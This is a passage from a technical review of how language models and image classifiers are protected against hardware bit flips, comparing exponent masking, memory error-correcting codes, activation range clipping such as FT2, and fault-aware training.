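Chen and colleagues make a similar argument using the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input. A network is stable if this constant is small, but a flip that multiplies a weight by 2^128 makes any bound on the constant useless. Confining the weights to a fixed interval prevents changes that large.

Limiting the size of the weights does not limit the loss of accuracy, however. A change of nearly 4 is enormous for a model whose typical weight is around 0.05, and later layers can magnify its effect. A single flip usually changes a weight by much less, though it can still turn 0.05 into 0.8, reverse its sign or reduce it almost to zero. Such changes become a problem when they affect many weights at once, as they do at the error rates in the FlipGuard experiments.

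The bound also applies only to numbers below 2, and activations often exceed that. An activation of 8 has the exponent code 10000010. Flipping the second exponent bit, which is worth 64, multiplies the activation by 2^64, to about 1.5 × 10^20. Holding the top bit at 0 would corrupt the activation even without a fault, because that bit should be 1.

This probably explains a result that seems to count against protecting only the top exponent bit. In *RangeGuard*, Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in Llama-3.2-1B in BF16, one bit position at a time. Flips in the sign and mantissa had no significant effect up to a per-bit error rate of 10^−5. Flips in the top exponent bit made 10 of 100 runs collapse at a rate of 10^−11 (about 1.5 flips per run) and 1 of 100 at 10^−12 (about 0.15 flips per run), which is roughly one collapse for every fifteen flips at both rates. But by 10^−8 the other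 exponent bits also did severe damage, and Ko and colleagues conclude that at higher error rates a defence has to cover more than the top exponent bit.

The experiment injected faults into activations as well as weights, and the paper reports about 156 billion activations and 1 billion weights. Nearly all the flips therefore hit activations, where flips in the lower exponent bits can produce huge values. The experiment shows that masking the weights leaves much of the computation exposed, but not that flips in the lower exponent bits of clipped weights are dangerous at these rates.

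### When the mask has to run

A mask repairs only the flips that have already happened. Running it once after loading the model achieves little, because the weights have just come from storage and the flips that matter occur over the following hours or weeks. A simulation can hide this problem if researchers inject all the faults before the test begins, because a single pass of the mask afterwards repairs every flipped top exponent bit.

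In a real system, the software could mask each weight every time the processor reads it. This also works for a permanently faulty cell, which would return to 1 if the software wrote a 0 into it. Alternatively, the software could mask all the weights in memory at regular intervals, but a flipped weight would then corrupt the output until the next pass.

A model with 8 billion BF16 weights occupies 16 GB. An NVIDIA H100 GPU with a memory bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s needs about 4.8 milliseconds to read the weights, which it has to do for every new token. A separate masking pass reads and writes all the weights, which takes about 9.6 milliseconds and would triple the time per token if done before every token. Running the pass once a minute would take less than 0.02% of the GPU's time, but a flipped weight would stay in place for half a minute on average.

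Building the mask into the matrix multiplication avoids the extra memory traffic. The processor would apply the AND after fetching a weight and before using it, and one 32-bit instruction can mask two BF16 weights. When a GPU generates text for a few users, its arithmetic units are idle much of the time while data loads from memory, so the additional instructions might add little delay. But this approach would require modifying the optimized multiplication routines, and the slowdown could be larger when the GPU serves many users at once and has less idle time.

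Chen and colleagues did not measure any of this. They write that they modify the parameters during inference to keep the bit at 0, but they do not say how often, and the only overhead they report is the extra time for fine-tuning. FlipGuard's exponent-bit protection certainly takes little memory, but how much time it takes depends on an implementation that the paper does not describe.

### SAVE: checking against a copy

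*SAVE* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also uses the idea that a known range fixes certain bits, but applies it to the values a model computes. It needs no retraining and targets small models on devices such as drones and satellites. It relies on a region of GPU memory in which bits do not flip. NVIDIA's Orin, a processor for such devices, has about 5 to 6 MB of this memory, or 0.009% of its total. Moving the entire computation through this region made inference more than 1,000 times slower in the paper's tests, so SAVE is designed to use it only where no faster method works.

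The system has four stages:

- **Selection.** An analysis before deployment follows the possible range of values through the model and sorts the bits of each value into three groups. Robust bits barely affect the result, for example because a flip changes the value by less than 10^−5. Ranging bits are the same for every value in the expected range. The remaining bits are vulnerable.
- **Allocation.** SAVE splits the input matrices of each operation into four blocks and gives the blocks with the most vulnerable bits priority for the reliable memory. The weights always stay in ordinary memory.
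- **Verification.** While the GPU computes the next layer, SAVE copies the weights it has just used back to the main processor (CPU) and compares them with the originals there. It checks ranging bits by testing whether values lie within their limits, and it recomputes results that depend on vulnerable bits, using cheap integer arithmetic for multiplications.
- **Edit.** If a check fails, SAVE repeats the computation from the faulty layer onwards.

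In one example, a layer's outputs must lie between 0.1405 and 0.4926. All FP32 numbers in that range share their first eight bits (the sign and seven of the eight exponent bits), so a range check detects a flip in any of them. If we know only that a weight lies between −2 and 2, just the top exponent bit is fixed. If every weight were also at least 2^−31 in absolute value, the top three exponent bits would always be 011, and a mask could restore all three. The gain would be small, though, because flips from 1 to 0 in the second and third bits only shrink the weight.

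Zheng and colleagues tested SAVE on image classifiers and on models that control robots or make decisions. SAVE increased running time by about 8% on average, whereas computing everything three times and taking a majority vote tripled it. Accuracy hardly changed with up to 4,096 flipped bits, but unprotected models fell below 5% accuracy after three adjacent flips. On an image classifier, the running-time overhead rose to 10–15% with FP16 and INT8 numbers, which have fewer robust bits. SAVE also used 20% more CPU time and needed a second copy of the weights in CPU memory.

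SAVE detects far more flips in weights than FlipGuard's mask, since its comparison reveals a flip in any bit. But its results depend on the strong assumption that registers, caches, CPU memory and 6 MB of GPU memory are free from faults. Zheng and colleagues suggest that on other GPUs, testing could identify cells that never flip. This is plausible for flips caused by weak cells or RowHammer, but a particle can still strike a cell that passed every test.

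Zheng and colleagues did not test SAVE on large language models, which they leave to future work because SAVE would also have to protect the key-value cache. Checking the weights would also be slow. Copying 16 GB of weights over PCIe 5.0 (roughly 64 GB/s) takes about a quarter of a second, some fifty times as long as the GPU needs to read them for one token. SAVE would therefore have to check the weights less often, and the model could generate many tokens before SAVE detected a fault. Zheng and colleagues argue that chat systems can tolerate occasional errors because users easily spot irrelevant answers. Users would spot gibberish, but they are less likely to notice the fluent wrong answers that Sun and colleagues observed under faults.

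### Codes that cover only the important bits

An error-correcting code can restore a bit whether its correct value is 0 or 1, so it also works for large weights and activations, without clipping. However, the check bits take up space. Several designs reduce this space by protecting only what affects the model's output most.

*Making Strong Error-Correcting Codes Work Effectively for HBM in AI Inference* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes REACH, a memory controller for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked DRAM on data-centre GPUs. REACH uses Reed–Solomon codes, which treat a group of neighbouring bits as one symbol, so a burst of flips within the group counts as a single error. Every 32-byte chunk carries 4 check bytes, which can correct up to 2 wrong bytes. If more are wrong, the controller discards the chunk and rebuilds it with a second code that spans 2 KB. At a per-bit error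 rate of 10^−4, about one chunk in 270,000 needs this second step.

REACH can apply these codes selectively. It stores bits of equal importance together, so that one chunk might contain the top exponent bits of 256 weights and another their lowest mantissa bits. The controller can then protect only the chunks that contain exponent bits. Xie and colleagues support this choice with an experiment on three BF16 models. Random flips in the exponents quickly destroyed accuracy, while flips at the same rate in the mantissas did only mild damage.

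Protecting every bit, as REACH does, slows inference and takes extra hardware. In simulations of LLaMA-3.1-8B without faults, REACH generated 110.1 tokens per second, 21% fewer than the 139.3 with the usual ECC inside the memory chips. It kept almost the same speed up to a per-bit error rate of 10^−3, while the usual ECC no longer met the reliability target at 10^−6. Most of the slowdown comes from the check bytes, which add about 27% to the data that the GPU transfers. Exponents make up half the bits of a BF16 number, so protecting only them should roughly halve the extra traffic. REACH also needs a new controller that occupies 15.2 mm² of silicon and consumes 17.5 W.

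Ko and colleagues' design, RangeGuard, protects a short label for each number instead of the number's bits. The label identifies which of a few ranges the number falls into. In one example with four ranges, the boundaries are at absolute values of 2, 4 and 8. When the GPU writes data to memory, the controller computes the labels and their check bits, but stores only the data and the check bits. When the GPU reads the data back, the controller recomputes the labels and uses the check bits to detect any that have changed. If a label has changed, the controller replaces the corrupted number with a typical value from the correct range.

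The lowest range in this example contains exactly the numbers whose top exponent bit is 0. If a weight of 0.05 jumps to 1.7 × 10^37, RangeGuard detects that its range has changed and replaces it with 0.5, the typical value for its original range. FlipGuard's mask would repair the weight better, by restoring 0.05, although a version of RangeGuard with sixteen ranges can come closer. Like the mask, RangeGuard does not correct a change from 0.05 to 0.8, because both values lie in the same range. But it also protects numbers above 2, including activations.

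RangeGuard's check bits fit into the 2 bytes per 32 bytes that GPUs already reserve for ECC. Under simulated faults that often hit many neighbouring bits at once, unprotected Llama models lost accuracy at per-bit rates of around 10^−10. RangeGuard kept Llama-3.1-8B close to its clean accuracy up to 10^−7 and Llama-3.2-1B up to 10^−6. It checks every read, which adds one clock cycle. In simulations of an NVIDIA V100 GPU running eleven general computing workloads, this slowed execution by 0.008% on average. This suggests that checking every read is practical in hardware, but none of the workloads was a language model, and the figure does not apply to a software mask.

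### Storing check bits inside the weights

The top exponent bit carries no information when its value is known in advance. FlipGuard resets this bit to 0, but a memory system could instead store useful data there and restore the 0 when it reads the weight.

Guan, Ning and colleagues (2019), in *In-Place Zero-Space Memory Protection for CNN*, stored error-correcting check bits inside the 8-bit integer weights of image classifiers. Such a weight can range from −128 to 127, but in most of the networks they examined, more than 99% of the weights lay between −64 and 63. In this smaller range, the second bit always equals the sign bit, so it can hold a check bit instead. Eight weights occupy 64 bits, and a 64-bit SEC-DED codeword includes 7 check bits. If seven of the eight weights are in the smaller range, their spare bits can hold all 7.

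A large weight could still occur anywhere, and recording its position would take up space again. Guan and colleagues therefore trained the networks so that only every eighth weight could be large. After each training step, they set any value outside −64 to 63 in the other seven positions to the nearest limit. For the small network SqueezeNet, this initially reduced accuracy from 57.01% to 11.54%, but accuracy recovered to 57.11% after about four passes through the training data. When the hardware reads the weights, it corrects any single flip in the 64 bits and then copies the sign bit back into each spare position.

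At a per-bit error rate of 10^−3, ResNet18 lost 72.96 percentage points of accuracy without protection, 2.80 with ordinary SEC-DED, which needs 12.5% more memory, and 2.96 with the in-place code, which needs no extra memory. The in-place code and FlipGuard both limit the weights to free a bit, but the in-place code uses that bit to protect all the others, whereas FlipGuard protects only the freed bit.

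The same idea could work for FlipGuard's clipped weights. A SEC-DED code with r check bits can cover a word of up to 2^(r−1) bits, including the check bits. Eight BF16 weights below 2 occupy 128 bits and have eight spare top exponent bits. Since 2^(8−1) is 128, these eight bits are exactly enough to correct any single flip among the eight weights. FP32 weights have proportionally fewer spare bits, so a word would need ten weights. The hardware or software would have to decode each group before using it, which is more work than an AND operation.

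Such codes fail when too many flips occur in one word. Ko and colleagues tested two other schemes that store check bits inside the weights. Weight Nulling replaces the lowest bit of each weight with a parity bit and sets the weight to zero if the parity is wrong, so it misses any even number of flips. VAPI stores 14 check bits in every 64-bit block of 8-bit weights and can correct two flips. When random flips hit a 16-bit region, VAPI corrected only 0.2% of the cases but detected nearly all the others. Weight Nulling missed half of the cases. FlipGuard's mask avoids this weakness because it resets the top exponent bit regardless of how many neighbouring bits have flipped.

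*SANAI* (2026) applies the approach to language models with INT8 weights, again without additional memory. With 8% of bits flipped, which leaves at least one wrong bit in about half of the 8-bit weights, Qwen2.5-7B had a perplexity of 8.32 with protection and about 10^6 without it. With 6% of bits flipped, Llama-3-8B-Instruct still answered 83.8% of ARC-Easy questions correctly, and Llama-3.2-3B answered 84.1%. These results are for 40% coverage, so they are not directly comparable with those of a defence that covers every weight. When some of the check bits had to be stored in the protected layers themselves, accuracy at 6% fell faster than expected from the perplexity.

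### BF16, FP8 and integers

The mask works the same way in every floating-point format with the usual bias, but the clipping limit depends on the number of mantissa bits, and the damage the mask prevents depends on the number of exponent bits. FP8 has two versions, E4M3 (4 exponent bits and 3 mantissa bits) and E5M2 (5 exponent bits and 2 mantissa bits).

| Format | Clipping limit τ | Factor if the top exponent bit flips from 0 to 1 |
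|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1.99999988 | 2^128 |
| BF16 | 1.9921875 | 2^128 |
| FP16 | 1.9990234 | 65,536 |
| FP8 E5M2 | 1.75 | 65,536 |
| FP8 E4M3 | 1.875 | 256 |

The factors do not apply to weights from 1 up to 2 where the flip produces infinity or NaN.

BF16 suits the mask well because model weights rarely fall in the upper half of its exponent range, and the mask covers one bit in 16 instead of one in 32 as in FP32.

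FP8 is harder to protect this way. The largest E4M3 number is 448, and software usually scales the weights before storing them so that the largest one comes close to this limit. The top exponent bit is then 1 for every weight larger than about 1/224 of the maximum, which is nearly all of them, so a mask would ruin the model. A smaller scale factor that keeps all stored values below 2 would make the mask usable, but would leave only eight of the format's sixteen exponent codes.

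Integers limit the damage without a mask. Guan and colleagues convert a weight w to an 8-bit integer q with the formula

q = round(w × 127 / max|w|),

where max|w| is the largest absolute weight in the group. The model recovers the weight by multiplying q by the scale factor s = max|w| / 127. A single flip therefore moves the weight by at most 128 × s, or about 1.008 times the largest weight in the group.

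Integer weights also lose much less accuracy than floating-point weights in experiments. In Guan and colleagues' tests, ResNet18 with unprotected INT8 weights lost only 0.35 percentage points of accuracy at a per-bit fault rate of 10^−5. Ko and colleagues found that most runs of ResNet-50 in BF16 fell to almost zero accuracy at 10^−7. The networks differ, and the BF16 tests also included faults in activations, but these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

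The integer tests, however, presumably left the scale factors intact, because Guan and colleagues calculate the number of faults from the bits that represent the weights. If the top exponent bit of a scale factor flips, every weight in the group grows by a factor of 65,536 in FP16 or 2^128 in BF16 and FP32. Some newer formats store only an 8-bit exponent as the shared scale for a block of 32 values, and flipping its highest bit has the same effect as in BF16. Chen and colleagues describe FlipGuard as compatible with quantization and warn that lower precision may amplify the effect of flips, but their discussion does not cover scale factors.

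If 128 weights share each scale factor, a model with 8 billion weights has only 62.5 million scale factors. By the 1/N estimate, failures from flipped top exponent bits should therefore begin at a per-bit rate of about 1.6 × 10^−8 instead of 1.25 × 10^−10. Scale factors for INT8 weights are also well suited to FlipGuard's mask. They are always positive, and they stay below 2 as long as no weight in the group reaches 254, so the sign bit and the top exponent bit should always be 0. Masking these two bits would require no weight clipping and only one operation for every 128 weights. Storing three copies of each 16-bit scale factor and taking a majority vote would protect all of its bits and add only about 3% to the model's size.

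## Clipping activations to an expected range

The exponent mask suits weights below 2, but activations often exceed that limit. Range clipping protects activations by checking them against the range of values that each layer is known in advance to produce on healthy hardware. If a layer's outputs have never exceeded 5, an output of 10^38 almost certainly comes from a fault, and the software can replace it without finding out which bit flipped. Clipping needs no retraining, and it can also limit the damage from a bit flip in a weight, because an enormous weight usually makes the layer's outputs enormous too.

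### Recording the bounds and replacing outliers

Before deployment, the operator runs the model on sample inputs and records each layer's smallest and largest outputs as that layer's bounds, T_low and T_up. During inference, the software replaces any output x outside these bounds before the next layer uses it.

The simplest replacement is the nearest bound:

r(x) = T_up if x > T_up, T_low if x < T_low, and x otherwise.

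The software can also set the value to zero:

r(x) = 0 if x > T_up or x < T_low, and x otherwise.

Rescaling tries to preserve the differences between values that are too large. If x > T_up,

r(x) = T_low + (x − min f) × (T_up − T_low) / (max f − min f),

where f is a feature map, the grid of outputs that one filter of an image network computes. Values that are too low still become T_low.

In *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021) proposed rescaling and a method called Backflip, which uses a value's size to infer what kind of flip could have produced it. In a format with eight exponent bits, only a flip of the top exponent bit can push a valid activation above T_up × 2^64. The original value must then have been below 2, so Backflip returns 0. It replaces values between 2 × T_up and that limit with 2, and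 values between T_up and 2 × T_up with T_up.

Suppose a layer has the bounds 0 and 5 and produces the outputs 0.4, 0, 2.5 and 0.8. The next layer multiplies these by the weights 0.5, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.6 and adds the products to get 0.18. If a fault flips the top exponent bit of 0.4 in FP32, that activation becomes about 1.4 × 10^38 and the sum becomes about 6.8 × 10^37. The table shows the result of each method for this fault, and for a fault-free case in which an unusual input produces a genuine 6 in the same place.

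| Replacement | Corrupted 0.4 becomes | Sum (correct: 0.18) | Genuine 6 becomes | Sum (correct: 2.98) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest bound | 5 | 2.48 | 5 | 2.48 |
| Zero | 0 | −0.02 | 0 | −0.02 |
| Rescaling | 5 | 2.48 | 5 | 2.48 |
| Backflip | 0 | −0.02 | 5 | 2.48 |

If a fault pushed an activation out of range, zero is a better guess than the nearest bound because most activations are small, but the nearest bound is better when the value is genuine. Rescaling always maps the largest value in the group to T_up, so it gives the same result as the nearest bound here and would differ only if several values were too large.

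None of these rules catches a NaN, because comparing a NaN with T_up or T_low always returns false. The NaN passes through unchanged, so the software has to check for it separately.

### Three studies on image networks

Hoang, Hanif and Shafique (2019), in *FT-ClipAct*, flipped random bits in the weights of two image classifiers, AlexNet and VGG-16. Their method sets activations above a threshold to zero. It starts with each layer's largest recorded activation as the threshold, then searches for a better one by injecting faults. The search scores four evenly spaced thresholds by the area under the curve of accuracy against fault rate, narrows the interval to the part around the best one, and repeats. The best threshold was always below the recorded maximum, so the method zeroes some valid activations in exchange for more protection.

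At a fault rate of 5 × 10^−7, AlexNet's accuracy, averaged over 50 runs, was 69.36% with clipping and 51.16% without, compared with a clean accuracy of 72.8%. Some runs were far worse than average. At a tenth of that fault rate, the worst run without clipping scored 13.66%, while the worst run with clipping stayed close to the clean accuracy. This suggests that clipping reduces accuracy only slightly when there are no faults, although Hoang and colleagues do not report that figure separately or give a running time.

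*A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020) introduced Ranger, which sets out-of-range values to the nearest bound. Ranger targets faults in computation and assumes that error-correcting codes protect the memory. Its bounds come from a random 20% of the training data, and finding them took about an hour for the largest network.

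Ranger also applies the bounds of an activation function to certain operations that follow it. In the paper's example, an activation function with an upper bound of 10 feeds a pooling step, which passes on the largest of several values. A fault changes the pooling result from 2 to 1,026. Pooling cannot produce a value larger than its largest input, so the bound of 10 also applies to its result, and Ranger clips the 1,026 to 10 immediately. If the next activation function had an upper bound of 1,000, clipping only there would let the value 1,000 through, after the layer in between had already spread the error to all its outputs.

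In six image classifiers, single bit flips caused a wrong classification in 14.92% of unprotected runs and 0.44% of runs with Ranger. With two to five flips per run, two of these classifiers misclassified images in 47.55% of runs without Ranger and 0.87% with it. In two networks that steer a car, Ranger reduced the rate of wrong steering angles from 24.98% to 0.49% in one, but only from 20.42% to 7.35% in the other, whose final calculation magnifies small errors. Ranger did not reduce any of the eight networks' accuracy in the absence of faults.

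Ranger's usual overhead figure, 0.53%, is the increase in arithmetic operations. Average running time rose by about 2.4%, from 9.41 to 9.64 milliseconds, which is still small. A more important limitation is that the tests used fixed-point numbers, which have no exponent, so a bit flip could not multiply a value by 2^128.

Geissler and colleagues tested FP32 in three classifiers. They flipped bits in weights and activations, mostly in the sign and exponent. Without protection, ten flips per image caused at least half of the images to be misclassified after weight faults and at least 32% after activation faults. Setting out-of-range values to zero and Backflip worked best, with error rates of about 1% or less for weight faults and below 0.5% for activation faults. Clipping to the nearest bound gave much weaker protection against weight faults in VGG-16 and AlexNet. Clean accuracy stayed the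 same because no fault-free test image produced activations outside the bounds. There are no comparable running times, but in PyTorch clipping to the nearest bound takes one operation and setting to zero takes three.

Chen, Li and Pattabiraman rejected setting values to zero because it made VGG-16 misclassify three of five images, presumably the five out of 50,000 whose valid activations exceeded the bounds. If so, setting values to zero would have lowered clean accuracy by only 0.006 percentage points. It also has an advantage when a weight is corrupted, because a single wrong weight can push much of a feature map out of range. Clipping to the nearest bound then fills that part of the map with maximum values, whereas setting the out-of-range values to zero only erases it.

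### Taking the bounds from the first token

Ko and colleagues point out that most studies of fault resilience deal with image classifiers. Recording bounds is harder for a language model because the model is larger, each answer takes many steps, and the operator may not have data that resembles users' prompts. In *FT2*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2025) measured how long it takes to record bounds on 20% of a training set. For models with 1.5 to 7.6 billion parameters, this took 4.7 to 217.5 hours on an NVIDIA A100 GPU and up to 36.7 hours on the faster H100.

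The FT2 method avoids this step by recording new bounds for every request. A model processes the whole prompt to produce the first token of its answer, so this one pass yields activations for every prompt token. During this pass, FT2 records the smallest and largest values in each protected layer. It then doubles both and clips later values to the doubled bounds. It also replaces NaNs with 0.

Without the doubling, Qwen2-7B made more errors on mathematics problems than with no protection, because the unscaled bounds clipped valid values. Scaling the bounds by 1.25 solved most of the problem, and the exact factor made little difference from there up to 2.5, the largest tested.

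FT2 protects only critical linear layers. A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, and it is critical if there is no scaling step or activation function between it and the next linear layer. In attention, the critical layers are the output layer and the layer that computes the values, which carry the content passed between tokens. FT2 leaves out the layers that compute queries and keys, which determine how much attention each token receives, because the attention calculation scales down the product of queries and keys. In the MLP of a Llama model, FT2 protects the "up" and "down" layers but not the "gate" layer, whose output goes through an activation function.

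Sun, Zhu and colleagues tested the rule on GPT-J-6B by protecting all linear layers except one and injecting faults everywhere. Between 0.75% and 1.82% of faults led to a wrong answer when the unprotected layer was critical, compared with 0.29–0.38% when it was non-critical.

Their explanation is only partly convincing. They argue that activation functions shrink extreme values, but ReLU, a common one, sets large negative values to 0 and leaves large positive ones unchanged. Their stronger argument is that the non-critical layers produce many values between 1 and 2 in absolute value, which become NaN if the top exponent bit flips. Slides by Sun, Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with 1.586. Once FT2 has replaced the NaN with 0, the model can usually carry on, because each block adds its result to a vector that still holds the earlier information.

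### What FT2 achieves

The tests covered seven models, two reading-comprehension datasets (SQuAD 2.0 and XTREME) and the mathematics dataset GSM8K. Each run had one fault in the output of a linear layer: one flipped bit anywhere in the number, two flipped bits, or one flipped exponent bit. An answer counted as wrong if it no longer contained the correct information, so harmless changes in wording did not count as errors.

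FT2 reduced the rate of wrong answers by 92.92% on average. Without protection, the highest rate was 9.79%, for OPT-2.7B with flipped exponent bits, and FT2 lowered it to 0.27%. The table shows the average rate for each clipping method compared. Global Clipper and MaxiMals are earlier designs for image-processing transformers.

| Method | Linear layers protected | Wrong answers after a fault |
|---|---|---|
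| Ranger | none | 2.83% |
| Global Clipper | some, in attention only | 2.61% |
| MaxiMals | attention output and final MLP layer | 0.81% |
| FT2, bounds from the first token | all critical layers | 0.25% |
| FT2, bounds recorded in advance | all critical layers | 0.204% |

Which layers are clipped matters far more than where the bounds come from. Ranger did badly because it clips activation functions and a few operations after them, while these faults occurred in linear layers. Sun, Zhu and colleagues had to reimplement the three competing methods, so small differences among those three may not mean much.

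Most tests used FP16. In FP32 tests with OPT-6.7B and GPT-J-6B on SQuAD 2.0, FT2 lowered the rate of wrong answers to 0.14%. This is to be expected, since flipping the top exponent bit in FP32 produces an even larger number than in FP16, which is just as easy to recognise.

FT2 increased running time by 3.42% on average and by 8.91% in the worst case. Both figures include an optimization that combines the range check and the NaN check in one operation. The bounds take up at most 512 bytes, because FT2 stores only two numbers for each protected layer.

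However, the faults in these tests suited FT2, because they all struck the outputs of linear layers, which FT2 checks. Chai and colleagues note that injecting faults at this level omits details of how a GPU runs a language model, such as merging several operations into one. When operations are merged, a layer's output may never exist as a separate array that the software could clip, so a real system might have to build the check into the merged operation.

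FT2 also assumes that memory is free from faults, and this matters more for its bounds than for those of other methods. If a weight flips before a request arrives, it corrupts the pass in which FT2 records its bounds. An FP16 weight that has jumped from 0.05 to about 3,277 produces huge activations for many prompt tokens. FT2 would set its bounds from these activations, double the bounds and let the same error through at every later step. Bounds recorded in advance on fault-free hardware would expose the fault. FT2 therefore defends against brief errors in computation but does little against flipped weights, apart from removing NaNs.

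### Is the first token safe without protection?

FT2 has no bounds until the first token is finished, so until then it can only correct NaNs. Sun, Zhu and colleagues call the remaining risk negligible, but Huang and colleagues found computation faults most damaging at the first token.

The case for FT2 depends largely on the first token taking little time to generate. It took between 0.6% and 8.33% of the running time on an A100, so a random fault is unlikely to occur then. Sun, Zhu and colleagues also tested OPT-6.7B on SQuAD 2.0, injecting faults only while the model generated the first token. With NaNs corrected, well under 1% of the faults led to a wrong answer, about the same rate as when FT2 protected a whole run. They note that the first token is often an unimportant word such as "the".

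Huang and colleagues' largest body of evidence comes from multiple-choice tasks, where the first token is the answer and the model cannot recover from an error. They found that first-token faults also did more harm than later ones when answers were longer. On the programming problems of HumanEval, average accuracy fell from 42.43% to 38.48% with a computation fault at the first token, but only to 41.99% with one at a later step. With the first-token fault, the model lost about 9% of the problems it would otherwise have solved, many times the rate in the FT2 test. On GSM8K the difference was small, with accuracy at 59.97% for a fault at the first token and 60.47% for a later one.

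The two studies define "first token" differently. Huang and colleagues' first-token stage processes only the last token of the prompt, from which the model predicts the first word of the answer, so every fault in that stage hits the token that matters most. FT2 treats this stage and the prefill stage as one pass and picks the fault's location at random. In a 200-token prompt, only about one fault in 200 would hit the last token.

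Huang and colleagues' models solved about 5% fewer HumanEval problems even with faults in the prefill stage, so the definition cannot explain the whole gap. Correcting NaNs probably explains part of it. Huang and colleagues do not describe such a step, and a single NaN in an early token can spread through attention to every later token. The tasks also differ, since SQuAD answers are short facts that usually appear word for word in the prompt.

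Suppose, pessimistically, that every fault in the first pass does as much harm as a fault at the first token on HumanEval. If the pass takes 8.33% of the running time, unprotected faults in it would spoil about 0.8% of the answers in runs with a fault, three times FT2's average error rate of 0.25%. If the pass takes 2% of the time, they would spoil about 0.2%.

FT2's claim therefore holds reasonably well for long answers to short prompts, the case its experiments covered. It fails for multiple-choice questions, classification and other tasks with one-token answers, because the model finishes before FT2 has any bounds to apply. FT2 is also poorly suited to long documents followed by brief answers, because the model spends much of its running time reading the document, before the bounds exist. In such cases, the operator could record bounds in advance or compute the first token twice and compare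 the results, as Huang and colleagues suggest.

### Wrong values inside the bounds

Clipping cannot detect a wrong value that lies within the normal range, and most flips produce such values. For example, if an FP16 activation is 0.4 and the layer's bounds are −10 and 10, flipping the top exponent bit gives about 26,214, which is easy to detect. The other 15 possible flips give values between −0.4 and 1.6, all within the bounds.

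Clipping cannot catch errors that stay within the expected range, but these cause few misclassifications in image classifiers. Geissler and colleagues found that at least 98.9% of the misclassifications caused by a fault came with an out-of-range activation somewhere in the network. Language models may be more sensitive to small errors, because one wrong digit or sign can change the rest of a calculation. Even so, when FT2 used bounds recorded in advance, only 0.204% of faults caused wrong answers, so most harmful faults in those tests must have produced extreme values or NaNs.

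A bigger problem is that language models produce some extreme values even without faults. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports that one channel of a layer in OPT-125M reaches about 6, while the surrounding channels mostly stay between −0.2 and 0.2. A single upper bound for the whole layer has to allow for the 6, and FT2's doubling would raise it to 12. A fault could then enlarge a value of 0.2 sixtyfold without triggering the check. Sun, Zhu and colleagues show a layer of Vicuna-7B in which a few fault-free values reach into the thousands. FT2 sets out-of-range values to the bound because setting them to zero would destroy such fault-free values whenever they exceeded it.

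*Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) finds these outliers in a few fixed channels, mainly at the start of the text or at tokens with little meaning, such as a full stop. The prompt contains the start token, whose outliers widen FT2's bounds for everything that follows. This probably helps FT2 avoid false alarms, but it also makes the bounds much too wide for most later tokens.

Separate bounds for each channel would be much tighter. In Llama2-7B, the layers that FT2 protects have about 745,000 output channels in total, so two FP16 bounds for each would take only 3 MB. But a short prompt provides few values per channel, so the bounds would cut off more valid activations.

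The largest activation also has to be measured for each model. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) does this for 24 model checkpoints, mainly because one large activation stretches the quantization scale for all the others, which makes low-precision quantization less accurate.

### False alarms

A false alarm occurs when clipping changes a valid activation. Sun, Zhu and colleagues tested how often this makes an answer wrong when the bounds come from a different kind of data. They recorded bounds for OPT-6.7B on other datasets, including chatbot prompts, tweets, programming problems and translations. They then applied those bounds to SQuAD 2.0 questions that the model normally answers correctly. Without any faults, the share of correct answers fell by 1.09% to 1.81%.

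The test used only 50 questions. If each were scored once as right or wrong, the smallest possible drop would be 2%, so the figures must come from repeated runs or a finer scoring method that the paper does not describe. The figures show that unsuitable bounds can do harm, but they do not measure the harm precisely.

Wide bounds seem to be much safer. *NLI* (2026), which speeds up language models by approximating some of their calculations, measured the inputs to operations such as normalization and activation functions in several models. At least 99.9% of these inputs lay between −150 and 150, and clamping the rest to that range had a negligible effect on accuracy.

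A fixed limit of 150 would also be useful against faults, and the operator would not have to record any bounds. In FP16, flipping the top exponent bit multiplies a value below 1 by 65,536, which pushes any such value larger than about 0.0023 past the limit. However, the replacement value of 150 would still be a large error in a layer whose outputs are normally around 0.2, and *NLI* did not test its limit with injected faults.

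Even rare false alarms can outweigh the benefit, because they can affect every run while clipping only helps in runs with a fault. Let q be the share of runs with a fault, s the share of those runs that clipping saves from a wrong answer, and a the share of all answers that clipping itself spoils. Clipping improves accuracy overall only if

q × s > a.

In the FT2 tests, single bit flips spoiled at most about 3% of unprotected answers. Clipping with bounds from the wrong dataset itself spoiled at least 1.09% of answers. Even if clipping repaired every fault, more than a third of all runs would need to contain a fault before it prevented more wrong answers than it caused.

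FT2's own bounds are far better, but nobody knows whether they are good enough. FT2 prevents a wrong answer in roughly 3% of the runs that contain a fault. If one run in a million has a fault, FT2 does more harm than good once it spoils more than about one answer in 30 million. Its tests used 50 questions per dataset, enough to reveal frequent false alarms but not rare ones.

An operator could reduce this risk by using the bounds only as an alarm. When a value falls outside them, the software would repeat the step and keep the value if it came out the same, so a false alarm would add a little time but leave a correct value unchanged. A brief computation fault would disappear on the second attempt. A flipped weight, however, would give the same wrong result twice, so the system would have to check the weights themselves to tell it from a genuine outlier.

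## Training and fine-tuning on injected faults

Range checks miss wrong values that look ordinary, and the exponent mask repairs only one bit of each weight. Fault-aware training prepares the model for the errors that get through. The software flips bits or drops values at random during training, so the model does well only if its weights still work when some of them are wrong. The extra work happens during training, and the finished model runs at its normal speed.

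### RandBET and low-voltage chips

An early method of this kind came from research on saving energy in neural network chips. Lowering the voltage of the SRAM that holds the weights saves energy but raises the bit error rate exponentially. Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2020), in *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators*, proposed accepting these errors and training networks to tolerate them. SEC-DED could not handle the error rates they considered. If 1% of bits are wrong, 13.5% of 64-bit words contain at least two errors, which SEC-DED cannot correct.

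Their method, random bit error training (RandBET), processes each batch of training images twice:

1. Clip all weights to the interval from −w_max to w_max.
2. Convert the weights to integers of 8 or 4 bits and back, then compute the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) and its gradient.
3. Flip each bit of the integers with probability p, convert them back, and compute the loss and gradient again on the same images.
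4. Add the two gradients and use the sum to update the original floating-point weights, which still contain no flips.

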